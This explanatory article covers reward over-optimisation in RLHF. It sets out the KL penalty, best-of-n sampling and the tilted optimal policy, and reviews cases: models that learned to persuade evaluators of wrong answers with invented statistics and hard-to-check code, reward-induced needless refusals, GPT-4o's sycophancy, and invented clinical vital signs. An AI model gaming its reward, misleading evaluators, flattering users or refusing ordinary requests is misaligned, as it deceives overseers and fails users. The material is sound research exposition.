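# Reward hacking and degenerate outputs when a reward is pushed too hard in KL-regularised language model training

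## What is being optimised, and what counts as too strong a reward?

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring system gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. When the score comes from human judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score only approximates what the developers want. If they push the model too hard towards a high score, the responses can get worse while the score keeps rising, and in bad cases the text becomes repetitive, padded or incoherent. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from, measured by the KL divergence. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that most RLHF implementations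 include this penalty as of 2026. The reward and the penalty work against each other, so whether a reward is too strong depends on the strength of the penalty.

### One post through the pipeline

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips on what to bring and what to do on his first ever date, which is the next day. He is nervous, and he and a girl he met at a festival will cycle half an hour to the beach. The summary must be under 48 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

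Training starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate human-written summaries. This fixed starting point is called the reference model, written π_ref. Given the post, it assigns a probability to every possible summary, and we can sample summaries from that distribution. Its summary of the beach post is adequate but leaves out the nervousness and that this is a first date.

Next, labellers read a post with two candidate summaries and pick the better one. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of about 65,000 such comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggle to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons are almost as useful. People disagree about comparisons too, though, and the researchers in the 2020 project agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

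The comparisons then serve to fit a reward model, a copy of the language model with an extra output that produces one number r for a post and a summary. The link between these numbers and the labellers' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The gap between two scores is the log odds that a labeller prefers one summary to the other. Gaps of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 50%, 73% and 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only gaps, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and developers have to choose a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries average 0. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked four to nine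 responses at a time. The same formula applies because a ranking can be broken into pairs, 36 of them for nine responses.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy and written π, begins as a copy of the reference model. It writes a summary of the beach post, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's probabilities according to the score. Stiennon and colleagues repeated this for a million summaries, with no human reading them during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that the policy writes its own training examples, unlike in supervised training. The policy can therefore drift towards kinds of text that the labellers never compared. Training went well for the beach post, and the trained model's summary mentions the first date, the cycling and the nerves.

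The reward model's score is a proxy reward, the quantity that training optimises. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists other sources of proxy rewards, including labels from other AI systems and automatic checkers, such as a program that tests whether code runs correctly. The gold reward is the quality that one wants. It cannot be computed, so experiments use a stand-in. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and then optimised against the proxy models while tracking the large model's scores for the resulting outputs.

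Human judgements can also be a poor proxy for what researchers want. In the 2019 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the policies became "smart copiers" that took whole sentences from the source. The labellers liked this, perhaps because copying made accuracy quick to check. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, the labellers agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 25%.

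### The objective and the KL penalty

The policy does not simply maximise the proxy reward. It maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where E[r] is the average proxy reward over the policy's own responses, KL is the divergence from the reference model, and β, the KL coefficient, is the weight on the penalty. For a single response the same thing reads

R = r − β log(π/π_ref)

with π and π_ref standing for the probabilities that the two models give to that response. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05. A summary that the policy writes ten times as often as the reference model would therefore lose 0.05 × 2.30, or about 0.12 points of reward. A summary that the policy writes less often than the reference model gets a small bonus.

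KL divergence is the average of that log ratio over the policy's responses. Suppose there were only two possible summaries of the beach post, A, which mentions the nerves, and B, which does not. The reference model writes each half the time, and after training the policy writes A 90% of the time. The log ratio is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for A and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for B. Weighted by how often the policy writes each summary, the average is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 ≈ 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the policy wrote only A, the divergence would be log 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence is much larger when the policy favours text that the reference model rarely produces. If the reference model wrote A only one time in a thousand, a policy that wrote only A would have a divergence of 6.9 nats.

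As Lambert points out, KL is not a true distance, though people often call it one. Swapping the two models in the example changes it from 0.37 to 0.51 nats, whereas a distance would stay the same. Summing over all possible summaries of a real post is infeasible, so training code estimates KL by sampling responses from the policy and averaging their log ratios.

### Only the ratio of reward to β matters

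Doubling every reward while keeping β fixed leads to the same best policy as halving β while keeping the rewards fixed. The first change gives the objective 2E[r] − β·KL, and the second gives E[r] − (β/2)·KL. The first objective is exactly twice the second, and multiplying an objective by two does not change which policy maximises it.

The best policy (the tilted distribution) multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and normalises. In the two-summary example, if A scores one point more than B and β is 0.5, this policy writes A 88% of the time. The share is still 88% if the gap is two points and β is 1, but it rises to 98% if the gap is two points and β stays at 0.5.

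Reward strength is therefore the scale of the reward divided by β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without the reward's scale. Ziegler and colleagues normalised the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's samples, which gives β the same meaning across reward models. Not every project does this. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) notes that reward models trained under different settings can have very different output ranges, but its PPO runs were quite robust to this variation. This is slightly at odds with the algebra, and one likely reason is that the algebra describes the optimum, which a run of limited length may not reach. The same project lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325 when it used larger reward models, which makes the reward about 50% stronger if its scale is unchanged.

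In a more extreme case, Gao and colleagues set β to zero in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs. This made the reward strength formally infinite, and the length of training limited how far the policy moved. Researchers therefore report KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved, alongside β, which sets the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty. A reward is too strong once it has moved the policy past the point where gold reward peaks. That point depends on the quality of the proxy and can be found only by measuring it.

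### Best-of-n

Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimise a proxy reward, without reinforcement learning or any change to the reference model's weights. It draws n summaries of the beach post from the reference model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Stiennon and colleagues note that transforming the reward doesn't affect the result if the ranking is preserved. Doubling the scores selects the same summary, so β and the reward scale have no effect and only n determines how strongly the proxy reward is optimised.

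Best-of-n still defines a new distribution over responses, and its divergence from the reference model has a neat formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The formula can be derived by giving each response a number u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference model's samples that it outscores. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio between a response's probability under best-of-n and under the reference model. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives the KL divergence, log n − (n−1)/n. This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The divergence grows so slowly that reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples per answer, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*.

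The derivation assumes that no two samples tie, which also rules out drawing the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, which has two equally likely outcomes, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula can be badly wrong for one-word answers, but the error is usually negligible for long text. If no single response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is below 0.0005 nats when n = 16 and δ is one in a million.

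A nat of KL divergence does not have the same effect in best-of-n sampling as in reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n and PPO policies with equal average reward. Labellers rated them about equally good, but the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues likewise warn against using KL to compare methods, because a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the reward.

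### Over-optimisation, reward hacking and degenerate output

These terms describe different things that can occur separately but often appear together. In one of Lambert's examples, a policy repeats a rare token because the reward model overrates it. Such a policy may be raising its score, exploiting a flaw and producing junk at the same time.

In over-optimisation, proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues observed it under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. With best-of-n, every answer is an unaltered sample from the reference model, so the text has not collapsed and no policy has learned to exploit the reward. One could object that the selection step itself exploits the proxy's errors, so over-optimisation is not entirely separate from reward hacking. It also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new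 ones by the same measure. Lambert explains that an over-optimised model really has improved at earning proxy reward, even on new prompts, and that the fault lies in the measure.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the proxy instead of doing what the designers intended. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent learned to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. OpenAI does not describe an earlier period in which the boat raced well before getting worse.

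"Degenerate output" describes the form of the text, whatever caused it. Stiennon and colleagues mention that beam search, which generates text by keeping only the most probable partial sentences at each step, can lead to repetition. Beam search doesn't use a reward, so it can produce degenerate text without any reward hacking or over-optimisation.

Reward hacking has the least settled definition of these terms. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal one, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Across all possible randomised policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, but training may not find the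 hack. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is stricter, requiring the policy to end up with lower true reward than the base policy it started from. A policy whose gold reward climbs from 0 to 1 and then falls to 0.4 is over-optimised, but it is not reward hacking by this definition because it still scores higher than it did at the start. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the term more loosely, for any policy that exploits flaws in the reward at the expense of the intended behaviour.

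The looser usage fits most work on language models, but it covers quite different behaviours. The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes between fooling a learned reward model, gaming visible test cases, tampering with the environment that runs the tests, and neglecting whatever the score leaves out. It argues against combining them into a single rate.

### Goodhart's law and reward shaping

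These failures are examples of Goodhart's law. In its popular version, a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, and his original point, which Lambert quotes, was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

Goodhart's law is too general to predict that gold reward will fall. Gao and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with the same variance, gold reward rises on average half as much as proxy reward, but it never falls, however strongly one selects for the proxy. Gold reward did fall in their experiments, so either the noise was not normally distributed or the proxy had errors other than independent noise.

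One response is to change the reward itself, which is called reward shaping. The term has two meanings. In classical reinforcement learning, it means giving an agent extra rewards to guide it towards a distant goal. This can backfire. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) interpret the racing boat as an example, in which the points for hitting targets were a shaping reward that made circling the best strategy. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that the extra rewards certain to leave the best policy unchanged are the potential-based ones.

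In work on language models, reward shaping usually means passing the reward model's score through a function before training on it, to reduce the reward for extreme scores. Fu and colleagues compare several such functions, including clipping extreme scores, rescaling by a running average and spread, and squeezing scores through an S-shaped curve. The classical guarantees about which changes preserve the best policy do not carry over. Ng and colleagues include multiplication by a positive constant among those changes, but it does not preserve the best policy under a KL penalty, because halving the reward has the same effect as doubling β. A reward ceiling gives any two responses that score above it the same reward, however far apart their original scores were, which no choice of β can do.

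## What do models produce when the reward is pushed too hard?

Models produce outputs ranging from gibberish to fluent answers that convince people of something false. Gibberish is the easiest to catch. Researchers on an early OpenAI project got it when they removed the KL penalty.

### Gibberish, a flipped sign and copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue book excerpts for 24 tokens in a positive tone. In one set of runs, they replaced the human labellers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews and used its log odds that the text was positive as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the policy wrote the same string in every published sample, ending in "instantly easily easily easily", whether the excerpt was about a woman's love for a man or an exploded aircraft. The classifier scored such strings at about +8.0 on average, which corresponds to 99.97% certainty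 that the text is positive.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying unpredictable. The strings varied a little more from sample to sample, but they were still gibberish and scored just as well. An entropy bonus favours any kind of variety, whereas the KL penalty favours text like the reference model's. The reward covered only tone, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Removing it took away part of the task description, so these samples may overstate what happens when the reward also covers coherence.

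A bug in the same project had a very different result. Ziegler and colleagues explain that it flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually produce incoherent text, but also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. A reversed penalty should push the policy away from natural language, but the explanation makes sense if the first flip applied to the whole training signal, r − β log(π/π_ref), and turned it into −r + β log(π/π_ref). Flipping the penalty term again then gives −r − β log(π/π_ref), which reverses the reward but keeps the normal penalty.

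The outcome fits this reading, since the policy wrote natural language with content that labellers would rate among the worst. They had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

The project's summarisers, the "smart copiers" of the previous section, had a correct reward and a working penalty. They copied 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% of those in their news summaries whole from the source. Policies that started from a model already trained on human-written summaries copied far less, 6% and 30%. The labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but were not told to penalise copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from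 each dataset and judged 26 of the copying policies' Reddit summaries and 29 of their news summaries accurate, against 11 and 20 for the policies that copied less.

Labellers preferred the copied Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. They also slightly preferred a baseline that took the first three sentences of the post. It is debatable whether the copying counts as a failure, because the copied summaries were accurate and readable. But Ziegler and colleagues had wanted summaries in the model's own words, and they say the model "degenerated to copying" but at least does not produce false statements.

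### Over-optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy they had deliberately over-optimised against an early reward model. Its KL divergence from the reference model was about 250 nats, past the point where labellers' ratings began to fall. The summaries are angry complaints that follow the same pattern. Somebody is "stubbornly" doing something, this is "negatively effecting" something else, and the text ends with swearing and a plea such as "pls halp". The pattern recurs in summaries about a landlord who hasn't repaired a fridge, a roommate who pockets rent and a girlfriend who talks to her ex.

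Stiennon and colleagues call the samples long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but add that they still reflect the rough gist of the posts, which is a little generous in places. In the human-written summary of one post, someone has left a password saved on a work computer, and their replacement watches Netflix all day. The policy's summary mentions neither and describes an employee who keeps postponing a replacement. Still, the output depends on the post, unlike the sentiment policy's gibberish.

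The reward model's bias towards long summaries probably contributed to the length. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether a later reward model scored the improved versions higher. When an edit shortened the summary, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

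### Longer answers

Answers also get longer in runs that look healthy. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, which contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions; from 203 to 257 on technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes; and from 59 to 94 on dialogues with synthetic preferences.

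To measure how much of the reward increase came from length, they sorted the answers from before and after training into 20-token length bins and compared rewards within each bin. Improvements at a given length accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on the dialogues, and 53% on the technical questions, where the answers were already close to the length limit.

They then replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on length, which peaked at a target length (156 tokens for WebGPT). A panel of simulated judges built on OpenAI models preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO with the learned reward model. On the dialogues, the figures were 64% for the length-only reward and 63% for the learned reward model.

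However, the length-only policy had learned something besides length. Singhal and colleagues also drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-only policy, but won only 48% of comparisons. They suggest that the KL penalty explains this, because repetitive padding would be unlikely under the reference model, so a penalised policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. When they removed the penalty, the length-only policy averaged 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

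Tripling the KL penalty's coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, but the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers only 45% of the time. It barely changed the length of answers on the other two datasets. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on WebGPT and the technical questions, where the reward no longer rose.

The problem seems to start in the reward model. On WebGPT, its scores correlated with length at 0.72, and 61.5% of the time it picked the answer that people preferred. After the researchers balanced the training data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones, this accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Apparently, most of what the reward model had learned from this dataset was to score longer answers higher.

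The experiments show that both the reward and the win rate can rise while little changes except length. They don't prove that the longer answers were worse. The judges favoured those answers, although Singhal and colleagues warn that the judges may have a length bias too.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Training can also exploit the weaknesses of human judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on tests they wrote themselves.

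For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was general, based on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. The other was task-specific, based on human ratings of similar arguments. For the programs, an automatic checker gave the reward if a program passed the two simplest tests the dataset had for that problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. The dataset averages 34 tests per problem.

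In all three set-ups people approved more of the outputs after training, and correctness barely improved.

| Training reward | Human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

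The last column covers only the items that the model got wrong both before and after training. For the programs, approval and the error rate each rose by about 14 points. If correctness stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to programs that don't work.

The trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and supported them with plausible invented statistics. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators couldn't find errors by reading and had to rely on tests. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass every one. One program that did so passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them, yet was easier for the evaluator to identify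 as wrong.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness as a control, correctness improved and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the result, rather than reinforcement learning itself. However, the evaluators had limited time, and the models were small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues also compared models before and after training instead of varying the strength of the reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much optimisation the effect requires.

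### Automatic checkers

Rule-based checkers have no human weaknesses, but they measure only what their rules specify. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images. When the reward for chart questions depended only on the response's format, it rose 4.7-fold during training while accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

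The factor of 4.7 shouldn't be taken too literally, because it depends on where the reward scale puts zero. Learning the required format is also what this reward was meant to encourage. More worryingly, a much larger model acting as judge scored the responses lower relative to the starting model's as training went on. Rewards that also checked the answer yielded over four times as much accuracy per unit of reward.

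The main experiments used questions about images that were harmless, risky or somewhere in between, and the model had to decide whether to answer. In the crudest version, refusing a risky request earned 3 points and answering it lost 3. On a harmless request, answering earned 1.5 points and refusing lost 1.5. If the model can't tell which of these two kinds it is facing and puts the chance of risk at p, refusing earns 4.5p − 1.5 on average and answering earns 1.5 − 4.5p, so refusing scores higher whenever p is above one third. In-between requests earned 2 points for a refusal and 0.5 for an answer, which also favoured refusing.

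The models refused too much. The judge classified 42.6% of responses from the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, as reward hacking, which its instructions defined mainly as needless refusals and generic answers. The figure was 18.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model, but the judge still rated 54.9% of that model's responses worse than the starting model's. Adding points for word overlap with a reference answer lowered the smallest model's reward-hacking rate to 25.5%.

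Yao and colleagues argue that training created these failures rather than just leaving old ones in place. They note that hacking is more common among the responses where the reward went up. On its own this is weak evidence, because the starting model's response to the same question may have been no better. The direct comparison with the starting model is stronger evidence.

They also ran a stress test in which one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points and most other responses lost 1. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, the six-point gap was equivalent to 150 nats, enough to outweigh the penalty even for a sentence that the reference model would write once in a billion responses. Depending on the algorithm and model size, the judge classified between 45% and 68% of responses as hacking, and the worst runs collapsed almost entirely into the refusal template. The test is limited because no developer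 would choose this reward on purpose, and the other results are limited because all the models, including the judge, belong to one family.

### Released models

Lambert recalls that in 2023 commercial chatbots also refused harmless questions, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer, and users complained of "too much RLHF". He cautions against blaming the training method alone, since the companies' data guidelines and the instructions given to deployed models also played a part.

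The best-documented case of a reward going wrong in a released model is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an exchange Lambert reproduces, a user claimed to be a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

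OpenAI gave its fullest account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, which the software developer Willison quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

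OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. It did not report the reward weights or how far the model had moved. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Its account supports the idea that one part of the reward became too strong relative to another, but does not show that the reward as a whole was too strong relative to a KL penalty.

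Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked fine, and the users who tried the model in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the model. As with Wen and colleagues' evaluators, approval was a poor guide because it was part of what the training had optimised.

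ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came to light in 2026. Its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings*. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that one reward signal scored answers mentioning such creatures higher than otherwise similar answers, and that the habit then spread beyond that personality.

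OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's explanation is that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as training data. A habit acquired this way can become part of the next reference model, and a KL penalty would then help preserve it.

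### How common was the behaviour to begin with?

Some of these behaviours were already common in the starting model. Wen and colleagues' model made up evidence before any reinforcement learning, but this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and training made it more persuasive. Ziegler and colleagues' model copied the first three words of the article in 10.4% of its news summaries before training and in 77.6% afterwards. Yao and colleagues' starting model had already been trained to refuse, since about 12% of the examples used to prepare it were risky requests, each paired with a short refusal.

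Long answers were possible but less common before training. The longest of eight WebGPT answers from Singhal and colleagues' starting model averaged 141 tokens, so answers of 230 tokens, the trained policy's average, must have been rare. It is harder to judge how common flattery and goblins were. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update has no figure for how often earlier versions flattered people, and a 175% rise in the use of "goblin" doesn't show how common the word was before.

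The angry summaries and the sentiment gibberish are the rarest outputs under the reference models, which would almost never have written them. At a KL divergence of 250 nats, a typical summary from the over-optimised policy was around e^250 times as likely under that policy as under the reference model. Rarer text generally looks more broken, because a reference model imitates human writing and so its common habits read well. Amplifying those habits also incurs the smallest KL penalty. The main exception is the flipped-sign model, whose text was fluent even though an ordinary language model would rarely have continued an innocent excerpt that way.

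## Why does a stronger reward favour exploits and sameness?

The KL penalty falls most heavily on text that the reference model would rarely write, but it keeps rare exploits rare only while the reward is weak. A rare response has a fixed disadvantage because of its low probability under the reference model. The effect of its higher reward grows as β shrinks, and eventually outweighs that disadvantage. The same mechanism makes a policy's answers more alike, even when the reward contains no errors.

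### Deriving the tilted distribution

Take one prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where the sums run over all possible responses. Taking −β outside gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β]

The last two terms in the bracket are minus the logarithm of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). These products don't sum to 1, so we divide them by their total, Z, to get a probability distribution:

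π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π*, the tilted distribution, is the single best policy. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the formula to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975.

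Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimal policy π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. A smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence. A response with zero prior probability stays at zero, but this rules out very little because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability.

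Z is the same for every response, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

The first term on the right compares how likely the reference model is to write a and b, and it doesn't depend on β. The second term is the reward gap divided by β, which grows without limit as β approaches zero. If a scores higher than b, then for any small enough β the best policy is more likely to write a than b, however rarely the reference model writes a.

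### A rare exploit

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. An ordinary answer has reference probability 0.90, proxy reward 0 and gold reward 0. A good answer has probability 0.0999 and scores 2 on both rewards. An exploit has probability 0.0001, a proxy reward of 4 and a gold reward of −5. The numbers are invented, but the tilted distribution can be worked out exactly:

| 1/β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | KL (nats) |
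|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 54.8% | 44.9% | 0.3% | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 82.0% | 4.5% | 1.82 | 1.42 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 70.1% | 28.3% | 2.54 | −0.01 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 25.1% | 74.8% | 3.50 | −3.24 | 6.90 |

Proxy reward rises all the way down the table. Gold reward peaks at 1/β ≈ 1.9, where it is about 1.43, and then collapses.

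Each increase of 1 in 1/β multiplies both the odds of the good answer over the ordinary one and the odds of the exploit over the good answer by e², or 7.4. At first the exploit is so rare that nearly all the probability that shifts goes from ordinary answers to good ones, and each ordinary answer replaced by a good one raises the gold reward by 2. As ordinary answers become rare, the exploit starts to replace good answers too. Between 1/β = 2 and 1/β = 3 it gains 24 percentage points, half of them from good answers. Replacing a good answer with the exploit raises the proxy reward by 2 but lowers the gold reward by 7.

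As 1/β increases, mean gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between gold and proxy reward under the current tilted distribution, so the turning point is where this covariance crosses zero. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this identity to describe a proxy that keeps improving while the true value stalls or falls. In the example, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.99 on the reference model's own responses, so a developer who checked the proxy on those responses would think it excellent. The correlation turns negative just past 1/β = 1.9, because by then most of the variation is between good answers and exploits.

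Gold reward does not always rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists three other patterns: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. Small changes to the example produce the first two. If the highest-scoring response really were the best, gold reward would never fall. If the reference model wrote the exploit 2% of the time, in place of some ordinary answers, gold reward would fall from the start.

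Nobody can compute Z for real text, because it sums over every possible response. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by allowing only two answers to each question. A Qwen3.8-27B model answered trivia questions after a user had said they believed a wrong answer, and it could give either the correct answer or the user's. The proxy reward came from a judge instructed to reward agreement with the user. The model alone was wrong 3.1% of the time, while the tilted distribution at 1/β = 4 was wrong 37.7% of the time. The researchers made this judge bad on purpose, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary reward models.

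They also tried to repair the judge by replacing its score with the true one wherever they had a label. After 256 labels on answers sampled from the starting model, the tilted distribution was still wrong more than 33% of the time, because 97% of the sampled answers were correct and the judge's mistakes were on the incorrect ones. When they instead sampled from a distribution that covers the answers optimisation might favour, 256 labels reduced the error to 2.1%.

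The same thing happened in a real training run. Dandapanthula and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs such as blood pressure, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes from the starting model, then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses and has the same tilted optimum. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, and quality as rated by a stronger model fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When they instead revised the instructions using eight notes from the wider distribution, the share fell to 1.0% and quality was 0.658.

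The exploit in the table has a fixed score. Heavy-tailed errors, where a few scores are wrong by very large amounts, make the KL penalty even less effective.

### Sameness without reward errors

A policy can collapse even when the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues show that with no KL penalty (β = 0), the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Someone who asked for a story idea ten times could then get the same idea every time. Most people would want different ideas, even if that one was the best.

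Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to keep a spread of answers even for a task like translation, where one could argue that only the best answer matters. The spread shows how uncertain the model is, and a model's single most probable output is often poor.

They also cite experiments in translation, summarisation and dialogue in which maximising reward made text less fluent and more repetitive. These experiments are weaker support for their point. Maximising a perfect reward would make different responses alike, but a perfect reward would give a low score to a response that repeats itself. The rewards in such experiments are imperfect, so reward errors may explain some of the repetition.

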